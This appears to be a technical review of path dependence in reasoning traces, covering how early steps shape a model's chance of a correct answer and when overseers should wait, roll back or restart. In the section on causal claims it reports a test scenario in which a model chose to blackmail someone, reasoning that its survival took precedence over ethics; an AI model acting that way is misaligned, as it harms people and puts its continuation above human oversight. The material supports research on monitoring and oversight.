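# Path dependence in long reasoning traces and when an overseer should step in

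## Reasoning traces, overseers and what path dependence means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, often thousands of words, before it gives an answer or takes an action. This text is called its reasoning trace. A trace shows path dependence when its outcome on the same task depends on which early steps the model happened to write. If a model attempts the same problem twice, one run may start with a sound method and finish correctly, while the other starts with a poor method and never recovers. This matters for supervision because a long trace takes time to write, so a person or program watching it can step in before the end.

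The term "path dependence" comes from economics. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the QWERTY keyboard to illustrate sequences of change in which events far in the past, including chance ones, have an important influence on the eventual outcome. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled how such accidents can lock an economy into a technology that may not be the efficient one. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, applied the idea to language models as a "Beginning Lock-in Effect", though they credit it to a theory of human thinking.

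### How a model writes a trace and what an overseer can do with it

Language models work in tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes the rule as c_t ~ LM(· | c_<t, x), which means that token t is drawn from the distribution that the model LM assigns given the prompt x and every token before t. The model draws the final answer in the same way, given the prompt and the complete trace.

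Two runs on the same problem diverge because tokens are drawn at random, and the divergence can last because each token is conditioned on the ones before it. A model may write "wait, that's wrong", but under this rule it cannot delete the wrong line. Both the line and the retraction stay in the input for every later token.

An overseer is the person or system entitled to interrupt, redirect or discard the model's work. It usually relies on a monitor, a detector whose score indicates that something may be wrong. The overseer's mildest option is to read the trace without changing it. It can also wait, letting the model write more before it decides, or add text, such as a correction or a request to reconsider. It can roll back, deleting the latest part and having the model continue from an earlier step, or restart, discarding the whole trace and beginning again from the prompt. Finally, it can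 block the answer from being delivered or the action from being taken, which prevents harm but doesn't produce a right answer.

Adding text to a reasoning trace may have little effect if the model would not have written that text itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an insertion on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if it could not, as with a handwritten sentence or one taken from another model's trace. In the paper's decision-making tests, off-policy insertions mostly had effects near zero, and the model often ignored them or soon overrode them.

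### The outcome probability V_k

Let V_k be the probability that a trace ends in a given outcome, such as a correct answer, after the model has written its first k steps. This measures how well a half-written trace is going. V_0 is the probability before the model has written anything. A step can be a token, a sentence or a paragraph, depending on the study.

Estimating V_k is simple but takes a lot of compute. A researcher cuts the trace after step k, keeps the prefix (everything up to the cut), has the model write the rest many times with fresh random draws, and counts how often the outcome occurs. Several literatures arrived at this quantity under different names. It is the "potential" in Bachmann and colleagues' paper and the "continuation value" in the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The outcome can also be something other than correctness. Macar and colleagues used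 a test scenario in which a model has the chance to blackmail someone, drew 100 continuations per sentence, and counted how many ended in blackmail.

With N continuations, the standard error of the estimated success rate is the square root of V(1 − V)/N, where V is the true rate. The 128 continuations that Bachmann and colleagues use therefore give an error of at most about 4 percentage points, while four can give an error as large as 25. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, calculates that a prefix whose true success rate is 0.5 will still meet a threshold of three successes out of four with probability 0.31. Using more continuations reduces the error but takes more compute. Running 100 continuations at each sentence of a 100-sentence trace takes 10,000 partial runs, which is acceptable in a laboratory but far too many for an overseer watching a trace live.

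In an invented example, a cyclist rides to a village at 20 km/h and back along the same road at 30 km/h. What is the average speed for the whole trip? The answer is 24 km/h, because the slower leg takes longer, but 25 km/h is a tempting wrong answer. Suppose a weak model writes the following, and we draw 100 continuations at each cut.

| k | Step just written | Correct continuations | V_k |
|---|---|---|---|
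| 0 | (nothing yet) | 60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | "The road is equally long both ways." | 60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | "So the average speed is the mean of 20 and 30." | 10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | "That gives 25 km/h." | 4 | 0.04 |

The first step is true and doesn't change the chance of a correct answer, because the model would have reached it anyway. The second step contains an error and causes nearly all of the drop in that chance. In the few continuations that still end correctly, the model detects the error and restarts the calculation.

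Drops this sharp occur in real traces. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a trace in which a single false claim, "The only solution is x=0", lowered the estimated chance of success by 0.992. In another trace, a correct counting step raised it by 0.430.

### Why writing on does not raise the average

In 300 imagined continuations from the end of step 1, where V_1 = 0.60, the model next takes the plain mean in 100 and divides total distance by total time in the other 200. Of the 100 that take the plain mean, 10 end correctly, so V_2 = 0.10 on that branch. Of the other 200, 170 end correctly, so V_2 = 0.85. The average of V_2, weighted by how often each branch occurs, is 180 out of 300, or 0.60, the same as V_1.

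That is no accident of the numbers. Every continuation from step k passes through exactly one next step, so sorting the continuations by next step cannot change how many of them succeed. In symbols:

E[V_{k+1} | the first k steps] = V_k

A process with this property is a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) uses the standard example of a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their present holdings, whatever has happened so far.

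So continuing a trace does not by itself raise the expected success rate. A finished trace is either right or wrong, so V must end at 1 or 0, and the steps in between only determine which. This is consistent with reasoning being useful, because V_0 already includes the effect of all the reasoning the model is going to do. If the same model were forced to answer at once, its success rate might well be lower, but that is a different way of sampling, with a different V.

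The result holds only if the model, the sampling settings and the total token allowance stay the same. The allowance is easy to get wrong. Bulut gave every prefix a fresh 1,024 tokens to finish in, regardless of the prefix's length, and one model's traces seemed to contain breakthroughs midway. With 4,096 tokens to finish in, the same problems were solvable from a prefix of only 16 tokens. The apparent breakthroughs were the points where the remaining work began to fit within 1,024 tokens.

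*BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a stricter consequence. If each change in V along a trace is squared, the expected sum of the squares is exactly V_0(1 − V_0), which is 0.24 for the cyclist problem. The choice between the two methods contributes 0.125, just over half of that total, because V falls by 0.50 a third of the time and rises by 0.25 otherwise. The expected total is largest when a model starts at 0.5 and is close to zero when it starts at 0.98.

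Bachmann and colleagues prove that V rises on average from step to step among traces that end correctly. This is consistent with a constant average across all traces, because the rise comes from picking out the successful ones afterwards. In the cyclist example, the average V_2 is about 0.81 among the 180 successful runs and about 0.29 among the 120 failures, but across all 300 it is still 0.60. Even among successful traces, the rise is only an average. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, between 15 and 45 per cent of correct traces rose steadily, depending on the model.

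The same sorting explains how much a particular step should move V. Wang and colleagues show that each new token acts as a Bayesian update. It multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its frequency at that point in successful runs to its frequency there in failed runs. Before the fork, the odds are 180 to 120, or 1.5. The plain mean appears in 10 of the 180 successes and 90 of the 120 failures, a ratio of about 0.074. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 9, or V = 0.10.

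Because the chance of success is a martingale, waiting does not change the expected outcome, though it may give the overseer information. Rolling back at random does not change it either. An overseer who always returns to step 1 has a 0.60 chance of success, the same as the average for the traces it deleted. Rolling back helps only when the overseer can tell the bad branch from the good one. If it can, deleting "the mean of 20 and 30" raises the chance of success from 0.10 back to 0.60.

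Without intervention, at most one in six traces at V = 0.10 can ever get back to 0.60. Since 60 per cent of the traces that get back would go on to succeed, a larger share would mean that more than 10 per cent of the whole group ended correctly, and V would have been higher than 0.10.

None of this applies to the confidence a model expresses in its text, so a monitor that sees confidence grow in a trace is not measuring V_k. V_k obeys the martingale property by arithmetic, but stated confidence obeys it only if the model updates rationally. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether it does by comparing the confidence expressed at the start of a model's output with that at the end, as judged by a second model. It treats any predictable drift towards the initial leaning as "belief entrenchment".

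### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that the early part of a trace matters can mean that this part predicts the outcome, causes it, or makes it irreversible. Papers conflate these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Prediction is the weakest claim, and it can be true without path dependence. Hard problems produce both hesitant openings and wrong answers, so an opening can predict failure just because it reveals which problem the model is working on. Bulut measured this effect using AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is chance). On 192,315 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a score based only on the results of other attempts at the same problem, without the trace, reached 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations,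 and applied it after four tokens. It scored 0.849 across problems but only 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems did slightly better than chance by token 32 (0.556).

A causal claim says that the outcome would have been different had the model written something else at that point. Cutting the trace there and resampling can test this, because the task and the earlier text stay the same while the step varies. The claim must specify what the step is compared with, because the size of the effect depends on it. In the cyclist trace, the plain mean is 0.50 worse than the model's average next step and 0.75 worse than the better method. Models also repeat themselves, so an idea removed from one sentence may reappear three sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and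 then compared outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" look like the motive, but they were easy to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. Sun and colleagues tested the causal claim for whole prefixes by starting a model from the opening of a failed trace.

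Irreversibility is a stronger condition still. Step 2 of the cyclist trace caused a large drop, but one continuation in ten recovered, so the step was not irreversible. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, likewise argues that early random events in history generally shape the probabilities of what follows without determining it. Page also distinguishes processes in which only the intermediate events depend on the past from those in which the long-run result does. As an example of the first kind, one trace can use algebra and another a table of times, and both can end at 24 km/h.

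For a trace, irreversible has to mean that V is close to 0 or 1, where large changes are rare. Yang and colleagues show that the variance of the next change is at most V(1 − V), so at V = 0.01 its standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.1. Researchers who look for a commitment point, the step after which the outcome rarely changes, are looking for the step at which V gets this close to 0 or 1. Many prefixes are far from either value. Bulut ran four more attempts on each of 148 cases in which one to three of the first four had succeeded, and 55 cases ended with three to five successes out of eight.

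Even a V of zero describes only what the model will do if it continues from that prefix. If an overseer deletes the prefix, V returns to V_0, which is 0.60 for the cyclist problem.

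## How much a bad opening lowers the chance of a right answer

To measure the effect of a bad opening, researchers keep the first part of a trace that ended in a wrong answer, resample the rest, and compare the success rate with that of fresh attempts at the same problem. Let D be the drop, V_0 minus the average V_k over such openings. Several groups have run this experiment, mostly on mathematics problems, and report headline values of D from 12 to 27.5 percentage points. Some drop is bound to appear even in a model that corrects itself well, so these figures are easy to misread.

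### Continuing from the start of a failed trace

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B and several smaller open models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote 32 answers to every AIME 2024 problem. For each model, the researchers picked ten wrong answers, each from a different problem that the model solved on only some attempts. They kept the first 15 per cent of each answer's tokens and had the model continue from there 16 times. Every model's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points, an effect the paper calls the "Prefix Dominance Trap".

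Ten openings per model is a small sample. The 160 continuations measure those openings fairly well, but another ten might give a different average. If the drop varied between openings with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of ten would have a standard error of about 9.5 points. The agreement between models adds confidence, but less than it would if they had not all worked on the same 30 problems.

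Sun and colleagues used more openings, from correct answers as well as wrong ones. For each problem in AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they collected four correct and four incorrect outputs, kept the first 15 per cent of each, and drew eight continuations. The largest drop in accuracy after an incorrect opening was 27.5 per cent (apparently percentage points), for a 14-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. The largest gain after a correct opening was 20.2. Both are the extremes across several models and two benchmarks, so the typical effect was smaller.

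Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with the most informative design, in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They took one failed answer to each of 131 questions from the mathematics benchmark MATH500, cut it at every tenth of its length, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. Starting from the first 30 per cent of the failed answer lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 50.3 to 38.3 per cent, while starting from the first 30 per cent of a correct answer raised it to 70.3 per cent.

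Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, cut failed answers at several points and counted how many had already lost a large part of their chance of being right by each cut. Most showed a significant drop after only the first 20 per cent. However, the method tends to date the loss too early. It records the shortest prefix at which the estimated drop passes a threshold, so an unlucky batch of continuations at the first cut counts as an early loss even if the real one came later.

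An average drop also obscures differences between individual traces. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) followed failed traces by the model Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026, drawing 16 continuations at each of ten evenly spaced points. In the traces they display, the success rate is high at the early points, then falls sharply and stays low. A failed trace can therefore have a good opening. If V_0 is 0.60, an average drop of 20 points could mean that every failed trace has a V_k of 0.40 at the cut, or that a third of them have a V_k of 0 and the rest are still at 0.60. An overseer would want to treat these two situations very differently but couldn't tell them apart from the average.

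### What a drop of D means

Choosing traces because they failed already guarantees some drop. Openings with a low V_k lead to failure more often, so they are over-represented among failed traces. An opening with value V_k turns up among failed traces (1 − V_k)/(1 − V_0) times as often as it does among all traces. Averaging V_k with those weights gives

E[V_k | failure] = E[V_k(1 − V_k)] / (1 − V_0) = V_0 − Var(V_k) / (1 − V_0)

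The second step uses the martingale property, which makes the average of V_k over all traces equal to V_0. The drop is then

D = Var(V_k) / (1 − V_0)

Dividing both sides by V_0 makes this easier to interpret:

D / V_0 = Var(V_k) / (V_0(1 − V_0))

The denominator on the right is the variance of the final outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. So D/V_0 is the share of that variance the opening accounts for. If V_0 is 0.6 and D is 0.2, the opening accounts for one third of the variance and later steps for the rest. In the cyclist example, where the variance of V_2 is 0.125, D is about 0.31.

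D is zero only if every opening leaves the model with the same chance of success. A model that corrected most of its mistakes would still show a drop, because some openings would be slightly better than others. *Learning from Peers* concludes from its result that self-correction is weaker than people had assumed. The size of the drop might support that conclusion, but the existence of a drop cannot.

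The size of the drop also depends on V_0, the starting chance of a right answer. A bad opening that cuts this chance by a third lowers it by about 3 points on a problem with V_0 = 0.1 and by 30 points on one with V_0 = 0.9. A stronger model can therefore show a larger drop than a weaker one even if its answers depend no more on the opening.

For openings of correct traces, the same argument gives a gain of Var(V_k)/V_0. The loss and the gain add up to Var(V_k)/(V_0(1 − V_0)), which is the resolved share. The gap between correct and failed openings therefore equals the share, and no estimate of V_0 is needed. For Kim and colleagues the gap is 70.3 − 38.3 = 32 points, so the first 30 per cent of a trace settled about a third of the outcome on average. The largest loss and the largest gain that Sun and colleagues found add up to 47.7 points. On the same assumptions, the first 15 per cent of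 a trace settled at most about half of the outcome in any of their tests.

As a partial check, a single problem with V_0 = 0.503 should show a loss and a gain of about 16 points each, but Kim and colleagues measured an average loss of 12 and an average gain of 20. Averages over many problems can be uneven because each problem's loss is its resolved share times V_0, and its gain is its resolved share times 1 − V_0. A larger gain would be expected if openings settle more of the outcome on hard problems than on easy ones, though noise or the selection of questions could also produce it. When Kim and colleagues trained the model on failed openings, both the loss and the gain shrank, which is consistent with openings settling less of the outcome.

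Like the martingale property, the formula holds only if the sampling settings stay the same throughout, including the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. *Learning from Peers* drew its continuations at temperature 1 but used 0.6 in its main runs, and it does not state which temperature produced the failed answers or the baseline. If the baseline came from runs at 0.6, temperature may account for some of the 20 points. Sun and colleagues do not report a temperature.

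Cutting at a fixed percentage of the trace causes a smaller problem. The formula needs a cutting rule that doesn't depend on what comes later, such as "after 2,000 tokens", but 15 per cent of the final length depends on how long the trace turned out to be. In *Re²*, Wang and colleagues drew 128 responses per problem and found that longer ones were less often correct, even among responses to the same problem. The first 15 per cent of a failed trace therefore tends to be longer than the first 15 per cent of a successful one, so the shares above are rough figures.

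### How much of the loss added text recovers

Sun and colleagues tried to nudge models to reconsider by adding "wait" or "however" after the failed openings. These words often come before a change of direction in a trace. The largest recovery they saw was 9.2 per cent.

Even that may overstate the words' effect, since it is the best result from several settings. Jeon and colleagues inserted "wait" and "hmm" into failed traces and, as a control, unrelated words such as "turtle" and "banana". The success rates were all similar, and close to the rate with nothing inserted.

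Information from other attempts helps more. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* proposes a method in which a model works on the same problem in several parallel traces. At regular intervals, the model summarizes each trace in at most 256 tokens, and a routing rule passes some of the summaries to other traces. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the method narrowed the gap after bad openings from 19.88 to 7.81 points.

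That is a gain of about 12 points after bad openings. The same method raised the same model's success rate by about 13 points after good openings, from 74.38 to 87.50 per cent. If both gains are measured against the same baseline, sharing summaries seems to help about equally whether or not the opening was bad.

In a further test, every trace started from a bad opening of 30 per cent. Sharing summaries still raised the success rate from 28.75 to 41.88 per cent. More than a quarter of the traces would have reached the right answer alone, and a summary from one of these could be enough to correct a trace heading for a wrong answer, since checking a proposed solution is often easier than finding it.

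### Changing only the stated result

In the experiments so far, a failed opening can differ from a good one in method, arithmetic or just interpretation of the question. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate one factor, the result stated in an early step.

They began by measuring a correlation between early and final answers. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and made the model answer straight after it. When that early answer was wrong, the final answer was right 40 per cent less often on average. When they sorted questions into three bands of difficulty, the fall was 43 per cent in the hardest band and 33 per cent in the easiest. This sorting removes only part of the confound that Bulut's difficulty control addresses.

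Their second experiment is causal. They took a model's summary from the end of a correct solution, deleted the final answer and any sentence that gave it away, and used the rest as the first step of a new trace. In a second version, they also replaced the correct result wherever it still appeared in the working with a number that was off by 1 or 10. Then they added "Alternatively" and let the model continue, using temperature 1.0 throughout.

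| Model | Success after the correct result | Success after the altered result | Tokens written after the altered result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 8,087 |

The first model's 66-point fall is measured against a nearly complete correct solution, whereas the 20-point fall from failed openings was measured against a fresh attempt, so the two are not directly comparable. *Learning from Peers* gives this model success rates of 51.35 and 37.81 per cent on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, the two sets that Liao and colleagues drew on. A comparison with those rates is crude, because the sampling settings differ and the exact selection of questions may too, but it puts the altered version perhaps 16 points below an ordinary attempt and the correct version about 50 points above one. Most of the 66 points would then be the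 benefit of receiving the right answer.

The experiment shows how far a model relies on a result that is already on the page. The first model wrote only about 170 tokens more after the altered result than after the correct one, so it can hardly have reworked the problem. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 tokens in both versions and did better with the wrong result, but it also abandoned the right one more often. The formula for D doesn't apply here, because the altered text did not come from a failed trace. A model would also seldom write a sound derivation that ends in a number the derivation doesn't support.

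Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark in which each question comes with a faulty first step. Across eight open models, the largest drop was 11.4 per cent. How much an early error lowers the chance of a right answer evidently depends a great deal on the kind of error and on the baseline used for comparison.

### Restarting for the same number of tokens

A fresh attempt isn't free. If a model has already written 4,000 tokens, discarding them means paying for those tokens twice, and the fixed-prefix experiments mostly ignore this. Bulut put a price on it by comparing a prefix with a fresh attempt that uses the same total number of tokens. If a prefix is t tokens long and the model gets B more tokens to finish, its advantage is

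(success rate from the prefix with B more tokens) − (success rate of a fresh attempt with t + B tokens)

Bulut measured this on 89 problems of intermediate difficulty from the MATH benchmark with two models, which gives 178 combinations of problem and model. Prefixes ranged from 16 to 8,192 tokens, continuations and restarts all used temperature 0.6, and most measurements rested on four to eight attempts. To count as having value that fresh computation could not match, a prefix had to meet three conditions:

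- at least three quarters of its continuations succeeded, at that cut and at the next one;
- it beat the matched restart by at least 50 points;
- fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens did not already reach the same three-quarters success rate.

Only 1 of the 178 combinations qualified. The criterion is strict, and 84 of the combinations could not have shown a valuable prefix, because the model did not reliably solve those problems at any cut. But relaxing the margin to 25 points added only cases that a 4,096-token restart could also solve.

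In nine cases, Bulut could match the token totals exactly for a long prefix. Continuing beat restarting in all nine, by a median of 31 points, which seems to conflict with the previous result. Bulut explains this by arguing that a long prefix mostly saves tokens. The largest restart reached the three-quarters threshold in 11 of a slightly wider set of 13 cases.

Neither result measures how much a failed opening lowers the chance of a right answer. Bulut chose the traces behind the nine prefixes because their continuations were succeeding at the last cut, whereas the fixed-prefix studies choose traces because they failed. This selection produces an advantage for Bulut's prefixes and a drop in the fixed-prefix studies. By the martingale property, the advantage at equal total tokens would average zero over all traces. Nine wins out of nine therefore show that a prefix that is going well is worth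 keeping, but they don't justify keeping one that is going badly. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) addresses that case by cutting out the wrong commitment.

The 1-in-178 result suggests that an overseer who discards a trace and restarts rarely loses anything irreplaceable, and that the usual loss is the tokens already generated. How well this applies to stronger systems is uncertain. Both models, Ministral-3 3B and Gemma-4 E4B, are small, Bulut ran them in a compressed 4-bit form, and all the problems came from one benchmark.

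The two models also responded differently to restarts. On the later batch of problems, excluding those solvable almost from the first token, Ministral reached the success threshold on none with 1,024 tokens per fresh attempt and on 79 per cent with 8,192. Gemma reached it on 10 to 12 per cent whatever the allowance. Restarts therefore helped Ministral when it had enough tokens, but Gemma's failures mostly had some other cause that more tokens did not fix.

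### Problems where even a correct opening fails

A restart returns V to V_0, which doesn't help if V_0 is close to zero. Yang (2026), in *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, studied problems of this sort in models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers a program can check. Such training usually makes a model better on average but makes it worse on a few problems. The original model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL-1.5B, solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

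Yang calls a problem locked if the original model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. In a set of 1,060 competition problems, 33 were locked for ProRL and 33 for another trained model, DeepScaleR-1.5B. Some of these are probably due to bad luck, since a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 128 will go unsolved in 128 attempts more than a third of the time. But bad luck clearly doesn't explain others, since 13 of the 22 locked problems in a separate test of ProRL remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

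To test whether the opening was to blame, Yang gave ProRL correct openings for nine persistently locked problems. Each opening was the first part of a complete correct solution that the original model had produced. Yang varied the length of the openings and drew 32 continuations per problem at each length.

| Tokens of the correct solution supplied | Successful continuations |
|---|---|
| 128 or fewer | 0 of 288 |
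| 512 | 2 of 288 (0.7%) |
| 2,048 | 6 of 256 (2.3%) |
| 4,096 | 44 of 256 (17.2%) |

At 4,096 tokens, the model had nearly the whole solution in its context, but it still failed every attempt at five of the nine problems. In one geometry problem, ProRL deduced that two corner regions overlap, the step the correct answer depends on. It then questioned that deduction and went back to the answer that ignores the overlap, as it did in 125 of 128 attempts.

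The supplied text came from another model and may have been off-policy, which could explain part of the failure. But ProRL was trained from that model, so the style should not be very foreign. The failures also have a pattern that bad openings would not easily produce. More than 99 per cent of the attempts on locked problems ended normally with a complete answer. In the tests on the 1,060 problems, between 51 and 58 per cent of the attempts on locked problems gave the same wrong answer, against 32 per cent on unlocked problems of similar difficulty. The cause seems to be the training, which left the model reaching its most common wrong answer from almost any starting point.

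A fixed-prefix experiment would miss these problems completely. D cannot be larger than V_0, so where V_0 is zero, a failed opening does not lower the chance of a right answer. An overseer who restarted the trace, or rolled it back to any earlier step, would most likely get the same wrong answer again. The original model would be more likely to solve these problems, although it also rarely solves most of them.

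Training data may be one source of such behaviour. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained models on a route-finding task that begins with a choice between two branches, using worked solutions that give no reason for the choice. As training went on, the models succeeded more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given many attempts. They also became highly confident in whichever branch they took, including the wrong one. When the solutions ran backwards from the goal, the models did not have to guess a branch, and the number of problems they solved with many attempts did not fall.

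Their models were easier to rescue than ProRL was on its locked problems. A sampling method that made the first tokens more varied recovered part of the loss without retraining. So trained models stop solving some problems because they use too narrow a range of openings, and a different opening can still help on those problems.

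## Where in a trace the outcome becomes fixed

An overseer who wants to roll a trace back, or stop it before it leads to an action, needs to know where the outcome became fixed. Published estimates range from before the first word to about two thirds of the way through the trace. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers measure this point, and the rest comes from differences between models and tasks.

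### Forcing an answer or letting the model continue

A researcher can force an answer by cutting the trace after step k and adding the marker that ends the model's reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model then completes the sentence. Doing this after every step gives a sequence of provisional answers. On four-option questions, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) measures the probabilities of all four letters at each cut. A forced answer draws on the model's activations from the earlier text, so it can show a leaning that a second model reading the same words would miss.

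The alternative is free continuation, the resampling that estimates V_k, which costs far more than forcing a few tokens of answer.

The two methods can disagree about the same prefix. In the cyclist example, a model that is stopped after "The road is equally long both ways" might well write 25 km/h, even though 60 of the 100 continuations from that point reach 24 km/h.

Either method produces a curve, and the researcher needs a rule for choosing the point on it where the outcome becomes fixed. Some use the last change of answer, which they can identify only once the trace is complete. Others use the largest jump, but even a curve that climbs gradually has one. A third rule uses the first step at which V_k passes a threshold such as 0.75, but on an easy problem V_0 is already above that.

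### Two positions for the same trace

In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) ran Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on MATH-500 and cut each trace at every tenth of its length. From each cut, they drew eight free continuations and forced one answer. At the 10 per cent cut, at least six of the eight continuations were correct for 70 per cent of the problems, but the forced answer was correct for only 34 per cent.

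One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations from the 10 per cent cut reached −50, but when the model was forced to answer at that point it gave 50, and its forced answers stayed wrong through 80 per cent of the trace. The outcome therefore becomes fixed in the first tenth of this trace if measured by free continuation, but in the last fifth if measured by forced answers.

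In a finer test on 50 problems, continuations from the 2 per cent cut succeeded 90.1 per cent of the time and those from the halfway cut 88.2 per cent. Over the same span, the accuracy of forced answers rose from 32.4 to 91.2 per cent. The martingale property predicts this nearly flat V_k. Forced answers improve because more of the working has been written out.

A control in Wang and Zhu's appendix suggests that the model could solve the solvable MATH-500 problems from almost any starting point. Continuations from the 10 per cent cut were right 89.0 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over eight fresh attempts with no prefix was right 87.6 per cent of the time. The comparison is inexact because a majority vote usually beats a single attempt, but the opening evidently added little. The high early success rate is therefore mostly V_0, and passing a threshold early is no evidence that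 the opening fixed the outcome. This is a simpler explanation than Wang and Zhu's, which is that models know the answer before they can state it.

They also report that the success rate of continuations fell from 81.0 per cent at the halfway cut to 67.5 per cent at the 90 per cent cut, and suggest that late reasoning disturbs answers that were already recoverable. The uninterrupted traces make this doubtful, because each is itself a continuation from its own 90 per cent cut, and 82 per cent of them ended correctly. The length limit is a more likely cause. The appendix mentions capping continuations at twice the remaining length of the original trace. If that cap applied here, continuations from late cuts had very little room, much like those from early cuts under Bulut's fixed allowance.

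Forced answers have a weakness of their own, which is that they depend on the wording. With five different forcing phrases at the same 10 per cent cut, Qwen3-32B's accuracy ranged from 5 to 41 per cent. Wang and Zhu put a bound on how much the phrase must be interfering. If F_k is the chance that a forced answer is correct, then

V_k − F_k ≤ d_TV

where d_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that free and forced generation assign to any one event. The inequality holds because "the answer is correct" is one such event. A gap of 57.7 points at the 2 per cent cut therefore means that the added phrase shifted at least that much probability, on average. The model often wrote down an intermediate value, or a number of one or two characters with no clear relation to the answer.

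### Forced answers after every sentence

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after each sentence of reasoning on multiple-choice, numeric, search and tool-selection tasks. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32 per cent of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The forced answer never changed from the one the model gave without reasoning on about half of the multiple-choice questions, and it hardly ever changed on tool-selection tasks.

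In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied traces where reasoning made a difference. They discarded every trace where the model already answered the question correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the answer by less than 0.5. This excludes many traces that Datta and colleagues would count as decided from the start.

In the traces that remained, confidence tended to jump. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This ratio is the evidence for a boundary, since a trace would have a largest rise even if confidence grew gradually.

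The point in a trace where the outcome became fixed depended mainly on the model. Across four benchmarks of mathematics, logic and science, gemma-4-26B typically reached this point after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent.

Before the boundary, many traces pass through one or more confident wrong answers, which were largely the same across traces of the same problem. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, two independent traces of a problem typically shared about 70 per cent of the intermediate answers that appeared in either. So the wrong answers depend more on the problem than on chance differences between traces.

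In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) forced answers at every tenth of the trace and found that accuracy climbed steadily, with the steepest gains between 60 and 100 per cent of the way through. Each trace could still have a sharp boundary, because averaging thousands of traces that jump at different points would also produce a gradual rise.

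Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it. They corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 by adding or subtracting up to 5, then forced the model to answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Original answer survives: changes before the boundary | Original answer survives: changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
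| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the two conditions differ in more than position. The model had only the corrupted prefix when the changes came before the boundary, but still had the whole intact prefix when they came after it. A fairer test would keep the later text in both conditions. The later text also affects the answer, since heavy corruption of it changed the answer in 28 per cent of runs.

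Scalena and colleagues limit the claim because the forcing phrase itself pushes the model towards an answer it might later have reconsidered, and because later text may matter in ways that a forced answer doesn't show.

*VERS* (2026) measures how much that later text can improve accuracy. On 387 questions, a model reasoned until four forced answers in a row agreed, which took a median of about 540 tokens. Returning the settled answer at that point gave an accuracy of 39.5 per cent, 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue, so continuing must have changed the settled answer on at least about one question in seven. Ending the reasoning but letting the model write out its answer normally gave 49.4 per cent, only 3.9 points lower than continuing, so much of the loss from stopping came from how the researchers extracted the answer.

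Ballon and colleagues found a similar contrast when a stronger model took over a weaker model's trace at a point where the weaker model's forced answer was wrong. On GPQA Diamond, with 20 per cent of the trace supplied, the stronger model was right in 21 to 34 per cent of cases if it had to answer at once, and in 43 to 68 per cent if it could continue reasoning. With 80 per cent supplied, it was right in 16 to 25 per cent of cases if it had to answer at once, and in 26 to 50 per cent if it could continue. Reasoning that would give a wrong answer if stopped can often still reach the right one if continued, though less often later in the trace.

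Wrong answers do not all become fixed early either. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions about images, and scored the options at the start, at each quarter and at the end of the reasoning. In 33.8 per cent of the errors, the wrong option was scoring highest by the midpoint and stayed there, while in the rest it took a lasting lead later.

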